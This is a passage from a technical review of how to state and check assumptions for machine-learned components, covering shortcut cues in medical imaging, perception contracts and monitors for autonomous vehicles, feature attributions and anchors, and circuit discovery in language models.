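Two of the concepts that raised the score were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). But the images that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The researchers then drew such marks on artificial images of skin. On darker skin, the marks affected the model's output whether or not the prompt included worked examples. On lighter skin, they did so only when the prompt had no examples. A developer who edits the prompt can therefore change which cues matter without retraining the model, so a contract for such a component would have to cover the prompt too. The method needs access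 to a model's internals, so the researchers used a small, open model. Larger commercial models may respond differently.

The format of a medical question-answering test can give models a shortcut to the answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, drawn from six collections. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

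The correct option was often longer or more specific than the others, which gave the models one useful cue. The researchers edited 306 such questions to remove this difference while preserving the medical content, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options more often and the untouched wrong options less often, which suggests that the wording mattered and the questions had not simply become harder. A doctor with a real patient has no list of options, so accuracy that depends on how the options are worded will not carry over to the clinic.

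### Reducing reliance on a known cue

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ordinary training with nine ways of reducing shortcuts. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images, as in the example of the X-ray mark. In one task, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex.

The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.79 both on the original test images and on a set in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated. When the researchers reversed the relationship, so that the training pattern held in only 5% of images, the AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Repeating the rare combinations during training raised it to 0.84. One of the best methods also penalized any statistical dependence between the part of the network that predicts the diagnosis and the part that predicts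 sex, and reached 0.85. On eye scans with an artificial noise pattern as the cue, the AUC after reversal was 0.74 for the ordinary model, 0.90 with repetition and 0.98 with the added penalty.

These are large improvements, but each method requires developers to know the cue and label it in every training image. For pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead recommends further training on matched images of the same tissue. Developers then don't have to name every visual trace of a scanner, but they still have to suspect that the scanner affects the model.

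### Tests an integrator can run

The easiest test is to split the existing test images into subgroups and compare error rates. Suppose the first hospital has 1,000 held-out images, and the mark disagrees with the diagnosis in 50 of them. The model that uses both cues is right on 30 of these 50, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 46% to 74%, far below the 98% accuracy on the other images. If s is the share of images at a new hospital in which the mark agrees with the diagnosis, the model's expected accuracy there is 0.98s + 0.60(1 − s). The integrator can therefore estimate this accuracy from the new hospital's operational profile, provided that nothing else differs. In the pneumonia study, splitting the test images by hospital was enough to show that the 0.931 was inflated, even without data from Indiana.

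Subgroup tests need a known cue, accurate labels and enough cases. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labeled "no drain". In another of their datasets, only four test images from one of the two makes of scanner showed a collapsed lung. Subgroups can also differ in more than the cue. For instance, patients with drains may have had larger collapses that are easier to see.

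An integrator can separate these explanations by changing only the cue in each image. If reversing the mark lowers the model's accuracy on the same images from 98% to 60%, the model was relying on the mark. Erasing the mark is less informative because the model may treat a missing mark as a sign of health. Erasing every mark would then make the model miss sick patients, but wouldn't show whether it would also raise false alarms about healthy ones.

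Pathologists can make a realistic swap by scanning the same glass slide on two scanners. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tested foundation models on images from several scanners and found that the models' outputs for the same tissue still varied with the scanner, which is called scanner bias.

Swapping works only for cues that someone can identify and change. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can classify sex from brain scans even though clinicians generally can't identify the features involved, so nobody can simply erase them. They look for such cues indirectly, by checking whether the image regions that matter most to a diagnostic model also matter to a model trained to predict sex. An edit can also introduce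 a new artefact, and the model may respond to that instead.

Testing on data from other sites can expose an unsuspected shortcut. But a model may do poorly at a new site because a cue is missing, the patient population is different or the diagnoses are inconsistent, and the test doesn't show which. It may also do well only because the new site has the same practices as the old one. If the second hospital also sent its sickest patients to the machine that leaves a mark, the model would pass there and fail at a third hospital that didn't. The test is also imprecise for rare diseases, as it was with the 39 cases in Indiana.

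Most researchers don't appear to validate their models on independent external data. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%). An integrator who receives one of the other models should probably first test it on data from the intended site, then use subgroups and swaps to investigate any drop in accuracy.

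### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Many of the pathology results show only that researchers can identify the hospital from a model's embeddings. That does not prove that a diagnosis based on those embeddings depends on the hospital.

Müller and Berens's results show that a treated model can still contain a misleading cue but depend on it much less than an ordinary model does. One of their tasks was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the thickness of the pen stroke as the misleading cue. After one of the treatments, they could still read the thickness with 98% accuracy from the part of the network responsible for the digits. Yet when they reversed the relationship between thickness and digit, the treated model's AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model.

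An audit that relies on correlations can blame a cue that the model ignores. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumonia from the lungs alone. If an auditor's images carry a hospital marker mainly when the patient has pneumonia, the model's outputs will correlate with the marker. In 60 experiments with artificial images, the researchers reversed a misleading cue's relationship to the label between training and audit. A method based on correlations identified the cue's true effect 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their own method, which uses the model's internals. Their method was unreliable when the cue was an object's position in the image.

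But it can still matter that the hospital can be read from a model. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, could read both the tissue type and the hospital from all 20 models they tested, usually with more than 90% accuracy. To measure which had more influence on how each model arranges its embeddings, they compared each image's distance to similar tissue from another hospital with its distance to different tissue from the same hospital. On the main dataset, the different tissue from the same hospital was at least as close for 9.2% of images in the best model and 99.3% in the worst.

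The hospital tended to dominate tissue type most in the models from which it was easiest to identify. Models in which tissue type dominated also tended to lose less accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data that contained a shortcut. If the hospital can be identified from a model, an integrator therefore has reason to run a swap or a cross-site test, but should not treat that finding as a substitute for the test.

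### When context is good evidence

Doctors also use context, and some cues that look like shortcuts are legitimate. Wang and colleagues note that a question may be about a chest tube itself, and that a patient's age or sex may be clinically necessary. They therefore judge each cue question by question instead of banning whole categories.

Even the hospital can be valid evidence. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is five times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with this pattern has a 72% chance of pneumonia. At the NIH rate of 1.2%, the chance is only 6%. A model that takes the hospital into account will be more accurate at these two hospitals than one that ignores it. This becomes a problem if the integrator moves the model to a hospital with a different rate, or if the rate changes, so the contract should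 state the rates the model assumes.

Some cues, such as biopsy ink and chest drains, result from the judgement that the model is supposed to inform. A dermatologist marks a lesion after deciding that it looks suspicious. If the clinic uses the model to help make that decision, the ink won't be there yet. Stating how often the ink appears would not solve this, because the ink is missing when the clinic needs the model. The integrator therefore has to ask when each cue appears in the new workflow, as well as how well it predicts the diagnosis.

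## Writing contracts for learned components

The contract for the van's distance sensor needed only two numbers in its assumption, visibility and speed. The contract for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images needs an assumption about images, and nobody knows how to write one. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of about three million numbers, and no known formula picks out the lists that show a pedestrian. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

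Engineers have therefore looked for contracts that don't describe images. Some restrict only the network's outputs. Others bound its error as a function of the true position and a few measurements of light or weather. Still others attach a measured success rate to a named situation, such as rain at night.

### Working backwards from the rest of the system

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) left the network out of the analysis and computed what the rest of the system needs from it. Their example is an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and point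 no more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers divided the distances and angles into three ranges each, which gives the network nine possible outputs. They checked that the controller is safe if every estimate is correct. Then they let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and used an adapted version of Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer's algorithm to compute the weakest assumption that keeps the whole system safe.

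When the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees further right, only three of the nine outputs are safe, the ones that make the controller turn left. One of these locates the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway, which is wrong but harmless. An ordinary accuracy test would count this output as an error, but a test based on the assumption would accept it.

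The researchers turned such cases into conditions that testers can check on any image labelled with the aircraft's true position. If the network met these conditions on every image the camera could produce, the whole system would be safe, but testers can only check a sample.

The aircraft's true position is unknown in operation, so the researchers also computed an assumption that mentions only the estimates. They used it as a run-time monitor that aborts when the network produces a forbidden sequence of estimates. With 101 distance ranges, the monitor has only 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft together. In the model, the monitored system never becomes unsafe, whatever the network outputs. This works because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the commands alone determine where it is. That would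 not hold on a slippery taxiway. The model also treats an abort as the end of the run, so the integrator still has to provide a safe way to stop.

The proof doesn't cover how often the monitor aborts. The researchers estimated this from the network's outputs on 11,108 images. The network reported the middle range 96.2% of the time when the aircraft was there, but also 68.1% of the time when the aircraft was to the left. The chance of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

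### Bounding the error of a vision system

A perception contract states, for each true position, which estimates a vision system may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance:** within a stated range of positions and environments, every estimate is one that the contract allows.
- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the system safe with any estimate that the contract allows.

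If correctness and conformance both hold, the whole system is safe. Software can prove correctness by computing every position the vehicle could reach. The researchers have to check conformance by sampling, because they can run the vision system but can't analyse it mathematically.

They applied this to a simulated aircraft landing from 2.3 km away, using the real vision code. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The environment had two variables, the general brightness and the angle of the sun. They wanted 99.9% confidence that true conformance was no more than 1 percentage point below the measured figure, which takes ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000.

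The algorithm learns a contract from the samples and checks whether the aircraft could leave a safe corridor. If it could, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the worst estimates and learns a tighter contract from the rest. After 12 rounds, it found a set of lighting conditions for which the correctness proof succeeded. Measured conformance was 92.4%.

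In one unexpected rejected region, the brightness was close to normal, but the sun was low, at about 14 to 23 degrees, and its glare hid the key points. In dimmer light the same sun angles were acceptable, because the sun made up for the missing brightness. A separate limit on each variable would therefore either allow the glare or exclude conditions in which the system works.

In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, the aircraft always stayed in the corridor. Under the rejected conditions, it left the corridor in 8 out of 10. These results support the contract, but the safety proof doesn't strictly apply even to the successful landings, because it requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. About 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates made during those landings did not, or about 14 per landing. The aircraft presumably stayed safe because it can tolerate a few bad estimates,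 but nobody has proved that it can.

The gap is larger in the second study, in which a drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory. The vision system was so sensitive to the two variables, fog and brightness, that the researchers aimed for only 70% conformance and measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe. Li and colleagues say their figures hold only if the cases the system meets in use follow the same distribution as the sampled cases.

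A perception contract can't be checked in flight because it starts from the true position, which the aircraft doesn't know. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) reversed the contract so that it maps an estimated position to a set of positions likely to contain the true one. They used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad located by camera. The set missed the true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases, and the quadcopter landed safely where a controller without the set failed. The learned part is the inverse contract, while the vision program reads a printed marker and is not a neural network. The contract's statistical guarantee assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

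*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied the reversed form to simulated cruise control with two neural networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes. The controller acts as if the car were in the most dangerous state in the set. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the networks. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average.

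In the other 12, the set did not always contain the true state. On test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time, while the safety theorem assumes 100%. The recovery rate was lower, at 73%, perhaps because one miss at a critical moment is enough to cause a crash. *VISION-SLS* (2026) designs a vehicle's route and controller together, and its guarantee similarly requires a valid upper limit on the perception error. On a driving task, it was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method.

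### Combining success rates

Since nobody can show that a learned component always meets its contract, the contract can specify a success rate instead. Suppose a perception system meets its contract in 99% of drives and a braking controller meets its own in 99.5%. At worst, their failures never coincide, so at least one fails in 1% + 0.5% = 1.5% of drives. Both therefore meet their contracts in at least 98.5% of drives, however their failures are related. Assuming independence would raise this only to 98.505%. With 20 components at 99% each, the guarantee falls to 80%.

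The sum is valid only if the engineers measured each component's rate on the inputs it will receive from the other. Suppose the controller's makers tested it with readings that jumped about in 5% of drives, always within the permitted error. The controller failed in 10% of those drives and in no others, which gives the 99.5%. The new perception system's readings also stay within the permitted error, but they jump about in 40% of drives, so the controller now fails in 4% of drives. The guarantee for the pair falls to 0.99 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.95, even though each component still meets its contract as often as before on the inputs its makers tested.

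*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that applies this rule to a mixture of proofs, tests and assumptions. The tool requires both rates to come from the same distribution of runs. It also counts a run as a success for a contract whenever the contract's assumption is false, so a component can get a high rate from runs that hardly tested it.

One of their examples is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's makers guarantee its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's makers guarantee its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median can't fall outside the range between their readings, so it is accurate whatever the camera reports. This covers 35% of the cases, so the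 researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, they could guarantee a safe distance in 94.59% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55%. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%, with 99.9% confidence.

To get these figures, the researchers proved the properties of the median filters and the safety controllers with the proof checker Lean, but assumed the sensor makers' guarantees and the vehicles' response to commands. In the braking example, the assumption about the brakes alone lowers the result by a percentage point. The researchers tested the remaining cases in simulation and left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The braking example has no trained network, only a simulated camera that adds random noise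 to the true distance, so it is a better example of limiting reliance on a learned component than of writing a contract for one.

### One rate for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained a neural network to detect objects in road images. They divided its operational design domain into situations by weather and time of day and estimated a separate success rate for each. They added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation's counts so that a handful of cases couldn't produce a rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

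| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall rate does not show how poorly the detector did in fog. The fog result is based on only 22 people, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 45%, and it should be wider if several of them appeared in the same image. Even so, an integrator has good reason to exclude fog at dawn and dusk until someone has collected more data. All these rates are estimated from samples, under the assumption that the detector fails at a steady rate within each situation.

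The method also relies on identifying the situation correctly. Mislabelling 1% of the clear-day cases as fog at dawn or dusk would add about 42 mostly easy cases to the 22 hard ones and double the estimated rate to about 51%. Herd and colleagues found the same weakness when they deliberately mislabelled cases. They haven't yet tried to combine contracts for several components.

### Operational design domains and model cards

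Most developers describe a model's context in ordinary language. An operational design domain might list daylight, dry roads and speeds up to 60 km/h. A model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model, typically describes the model's intended uses, training data and test results, with the results sometimes broken down by group or condition.

These documents can serve as informal assumptions, and the integrator can read them, but their terms are often too broad. "Daylight with a dry runway" would include the low sun in which the landing system failed, and someone who had tested only at midday could write it in good faith. A card reporting that the detector above found 65% of people "in varied weather" would be accurate but would give no information about fog.

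In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a pedestrian detector should output the label "pedestrian" together with the evidence for it, where and for how long it is valid, how uncertain it is and under what conditions it should be reliable. They propose putting the assumptions into an explicit contract that covers factors such as sensor quality, delays and the operational design domain. They regard this contract as a record of what the developers expect rather than a formal guarantee.

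An integrator would need at least three things to turn a line of a model card into a usable contract: a success rate measured under a stated condition, the number of cases used to measure it, and a way to tell during operation whether the condition holds. "Works in light rain" has none of these. "Finds 95% of pedestrians within 30 m when rainfall is below 2 mm per hour, measured on 4,000 pedestrians" has the first two, and a rain gauge could provide the third.

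### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

Some systems check during operation whether an input resembles the training data and raise an alarm if it doesn't. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) points out that such checks depend on the model and the dataset and can't guarantee that a safety requirement holds. They can also miss a change in context. In the earlier X-ray example, the second hospital produces the same kinds of image as the first, but in different proportions. A check on single images would therefore find nothing unfamiliar, even though the models that rely on the mark are much less accurate there.

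Yang and Wang instead monitor the network's outputs. In their driving simulation, the detector had to detect a pedestrian within 30 m with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke this rule in 31 of them without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of those 29, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because someone the system had been tracking had vanished.

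With so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3.6% per scenario with 95% confidence. That limit is still loose for a car that makes several journeys a day.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must not label a pedestrian as a statue. Testers can apply this rule in a simulator, where they know what each object is, but a monitor on the road would need a separate way to recognize pedestrians. A second sensor, such as one that detects body heat, might help, but it would introduce its own context assumptions.

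### What to check again after retraining

Some of the evidence remains valid after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network.

| Evidence | Still valid after retraining | Needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest assumption | The assumption and the monitor, if the controller and vehicle are unchanged | Test results and how often the monitor aborts |
| Perception contract | The proof that the controller is safe with any permitted estimate | Conformance, on new samples |
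| Success rates by situation | The list of situations, if it still separates easy cases from hard ones | The rate in every situation |
| Median of three sensors | The proof for cases where radar and laser are accurate | All cases that rely on the camera |

If the new network doesn't conform to the old perception contract, the engineers need to loosen the contract or narrow the range of environments, and then prove safety again. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping versions of each contract alongside the model, its training data and its operational domain. They argue that engineers may not need to verify the rest of the system again if the updated component meets the same contract and its outputs keep the same meaning for the components that use them.

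Vin and colleagues similarly write that only the changed components need new tests. That is right when the evidence for the unchanged components holds in every run, as a proof does. But a new network can change how the vehicle drives, and therefore which situations the other components operate in, so success rates measured with the old network may no longer apply. In the braking example, the engineers would have to measure the unchanged controller's 99.5% again with the new network's readings.

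## Whether explanations of a model state their own conditions

A success rate measures how often a model works in the situations where it was tested. To judge other situations, an integrator needs to know why the model works, and researchers have many methods for explaining this. An explanation helps with reuse only if the integrator can tell which inputs it covers, what it holds fixed in the rest of the model, and whether it is true of each of those inputs or only on average.

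### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the parts of the input, such as words or pixels. Many methods use Shapley values, a concept from game theory that averages how much the model's output changes when a feature is added to each possible group of the other features. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose a value to replace it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference value, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result.

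Suppose an X-ray model outputs 1 if an image has a mark in the corner and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley calculation fills in missing features from a set of background images, half of which have the mark. For a marked image, the mark gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the integrator repeats the calculation with background images from a hospital where 95% are marked, the credit falls to 0.05, although the model and the image are the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats the background data as part of what a Shapley value measures.

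The result also depends on whether the method accounts for correlations between features. Suppose half the background images are both marked and unusually bright and the rest are neither, but the model's output doesn't depend on brightness. A method that fills in each feature independently gives the mark 0.5 and brightness 0, while one that uses only combinations that occur in the data gives each 0.25.

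According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the independent version shows what would happen if someone changed the feature, while the other version shows what an observer learns from seeing it. Researchers disagree about which to prefer, because the independent version runs the model on inputs that may never occur, such as dark images with a mark. An integrator probably needs the independent version, since a new context can break old correlations.

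Neither version guarantees anything about other images. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for neural networks and other moderately flexible models, a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature. The paper also reports that running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for the question can work better. For the X-ray model, that would mean adding and removing the mark and recording the outputs.

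### Anchors

An anchor is a rule of the form "if the input has these features, the model will almost always give this answer". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". The model has to give the same answer for at least 95% of random variations that keep both words. The rule applies only to sentences that contain both words.

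Stating the range seems to help people know when not to rely on an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict the answers of several models, including one that answers questions about a picture. The students could say "I don't know". For one picture, the results were:

| Explanation | Questions attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 61.5% |
| One linear explanation (a weight for each word) | 71.5% | 57.5% |
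| One anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% |

Here the linear explanation led students to answer more often but no more accurately. For a second picture, it raised accuracy from 68.4% to 76.3%, while an anchor raised it to 98.9%. The groups were small, but the anchor did much better both times.

The drawback is that many anchors apply to few inputs. Across three tabular datasets and three types of model, average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6% of test cases. For one prediction near the model's decision boundary, the anchor needed nine conditions for a person described by twelve features.

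The 95% is also an average over the variations the software generates. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the words outside the anchor with similar words of the same grammatical type. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes a default implementation that replaces them with a placeholder for an unknown word, which produces sentences that no reviewer would write. An anchor can therefore have 95% precision in the software and a different precision on real reviews.

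An integrator can test this without access to the model's internals. Searching a review for the two words shows whether the rule applies to it. To check the rate, the integrator can run the model on a random sample of 60 reviews from the new context that contain both words. If the model gives the predicted answer for all 60, the integrator can be about 95% confident that the rule holds for at least 95% of such reviews there.

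### Formal sufficient reasons

Some explanations come with a proof that covers every input in a stated region. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) starts from one input and a region around it, often all the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the model gives the same answer for every input in the region where those features are unchanged. A verification program has to prove this, so a single exception rules the set out.

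This is already a contract. It assumes that a new image lies within ε of the original and matches it exactly on the listed pixels. It guarantees that the model will give the same answer, but not that the answer is correct. The integrator can check the assumption by comparing pixel values, but almost no new photograph will satisfy it, since even a photo of the same pedestrian a moment later will usually differ by more than ε.

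*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) shows that the region an explanation covers can be larger, because it lets every feature outside the explanation take any value in its full range. For a model that assesses loans, such an explanation might guarantee approval for anyone with an income of $90,000 and no debts, whatever the other entries on the form. The guarantee would hold at any bank using the same model, as long as the entries stayed within the stated ranges.

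But a larger region makes the proof harder and usually means fixing more features. Boumazouza and colleagues note that exact methods quickly become impractical for realistic networks. Their method uses conservative bounds, which keep the guarantee sound but may leave unnecessary features in the explanation. It produced explanations for a standard type of image network on a common benchmark of small images. The researchers also warn that two features can each be irrelevant alone but matter together. If separate proofs show that the model can ignore either feature, an integrator can't conclude that it can ignore both.

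### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's internal parts that researchers say carries out a particular task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way of finding one. A common example is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The procedure is roughly as follows:

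1. Write a set of prompts for the task.
2. Pair each prompt with a similar one that has a different answer. Here, "Mary gave an apple to" would make the answer "John".
3. Choose a score, usually how much more strongly the model favours the right name than the wrong one.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the signal on one internal connection with its value from the second prompt. Record how much the score changes. For large models, researchers estimate these changes for all connections at once.
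5. Average the changes over all the prompts and rank the connections. Keep the smallest top-ranked group that preserves most of the score, typically at least 80%, when everything outside it is replaced.

The last step measures faithfulness, which is (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept)), where m is the average score and "nothing kept" means the model with everything replaced. If the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.2 and the model with nothing kept −1.0, faithfulness is 3.2/4.0 = 0.8.

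### A circuit claim as a contract

Suppose researchers use this procedure on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and report that "this circuit performs indirect object identification". As a contract, the claim would be:

- **A:** the model has the same weights as the one they studied. The prompts use the same sentence patterns and names in the same proportions. Every part outside the circuit has its value from the paired prompt. The score is the difference between the two names.
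- **G:** on average, the circuit's faithfulness is at least 0.8.

The short version of the explanation omits these conditions. The condition on the parts outside the circuit fails whenever someone uses the model normally, because those parts then process the actual prompt. To conclude that the circuit also produces the answer in normal use, researchers have to assume that the other parts neither interfere with it nor do the same job another way.

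The guarantee is an average, so it can hold even when the circuit fails on a group of prompts. If faithfulness is 0.9 on 90% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.81 (provided the scores have the same range in both groups). The circuit would pass, but if an integrator's users mostly write prompts like the other 10%, the explanation wouldn't apply to those prompts.

### Circuits on other prompts

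In May 2026, Rai and colleagues reported a test of how far circuits carry over to other versions of the same task. They studied four tasks and three models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, and wrote 32 variants that changed the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a circuit as failing to carry over if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation would explain.

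| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits carry over | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The overall figure of 43 out of 136 depends heavily on the box task, which accounts for three-quarters of the pairs. A fairly small shortfall can also count as a failure, but some shortfalls are large. In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. On one model, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A contract for that circuit would need to specify the object's position in the list, which the description "finding which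 object is in a box" does not mention.

In one of the 86 one-way cases, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three. These cases suggest that someone who wants an explanation to hold in a new context may do better to start from the more demanding variant, though they would still have to test it on the new context's prompts.

High faithfulness doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism either. When the researchers mixed addition prompts with box prompts, the usual procedure returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, with 98% of its connections appearing in at least one of them.

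The researchers therefore propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit carried over. In the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping, so it can't yet reliably find where an explanation stops applying.

### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit contains the same parts from one prompt to the next, and whether those parts matter more for its own task than for others. They studied six tasks on five models with two discovery methods, looking for circuits of large components (attention heads and whole processing blocks) and circuits of single neurons.

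To measure consistency, they found a separate circuit for each prompt and calculated what share of it consisted of parts that recur in at least half of the prompts. To measure specificity, they disabled a task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from disabling the other tasks' circuits.

| Circuit made of | Share of recurring parts (median) | Extra loss from disabling the task's own circuit |
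|---|---|---|
| Large components | 78% to 89% | 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 4% to 5% | 27 to 29 percentage points |

The ranges show the results from the two methods. Circuits made of large components are stable, but disabling one damages other tasks almost as much as its own. Circuits made of neurons are more specific, but they contain few of the neurons that matter for any given prompt. An integrator who disabled a circuit to remove an unwanted ability would risk damaging other abilities if the circuit was made of large components, and missing much of the mechanism if it was made of neurons.

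The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. For large components, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56 on average. A contract for a circuit should therefore name the method that found it and the size of its parts. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared components may be general-purpose machinery that many tasks need, in which case the overlap reflects the model and is not an error. Even so, calling such a component part of "the addition circuit" would mislead someone who planned to change it.

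### Asking researchers to disclose their assumptions

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argued that papers which make causal claims about a model's internal parts should state the assumptions behind those claims. They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
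4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They argue that a good score doesn't establish a cause. For example, replacing a signal may change the answer because it activates a parallel route that the model doesn't normally use. They cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a direction unrelated to the feature under study had the same effect as changing the supposedly correct one.

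Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four branches of the field, and one person coded them. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not discuss them at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three included a partial sensitivity check.

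Two people then coded 30 papers and again reported no dedicated sections. They found that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. This larger audit is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the paper had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say that neither sample measures how common the problem is, and that their argument rests on the logic of causal claims.

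They respond to three objections. The first is that the field is engineering rather than causal science. They reply that authors can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. That is fair to authors but of little help to an integrator, who needs a causal claim to know what will happen if something changes. The second objection is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that they aren't imposing any particular theory of causation. The third is that authors might fill the section with standard phrases. They concede this and want reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

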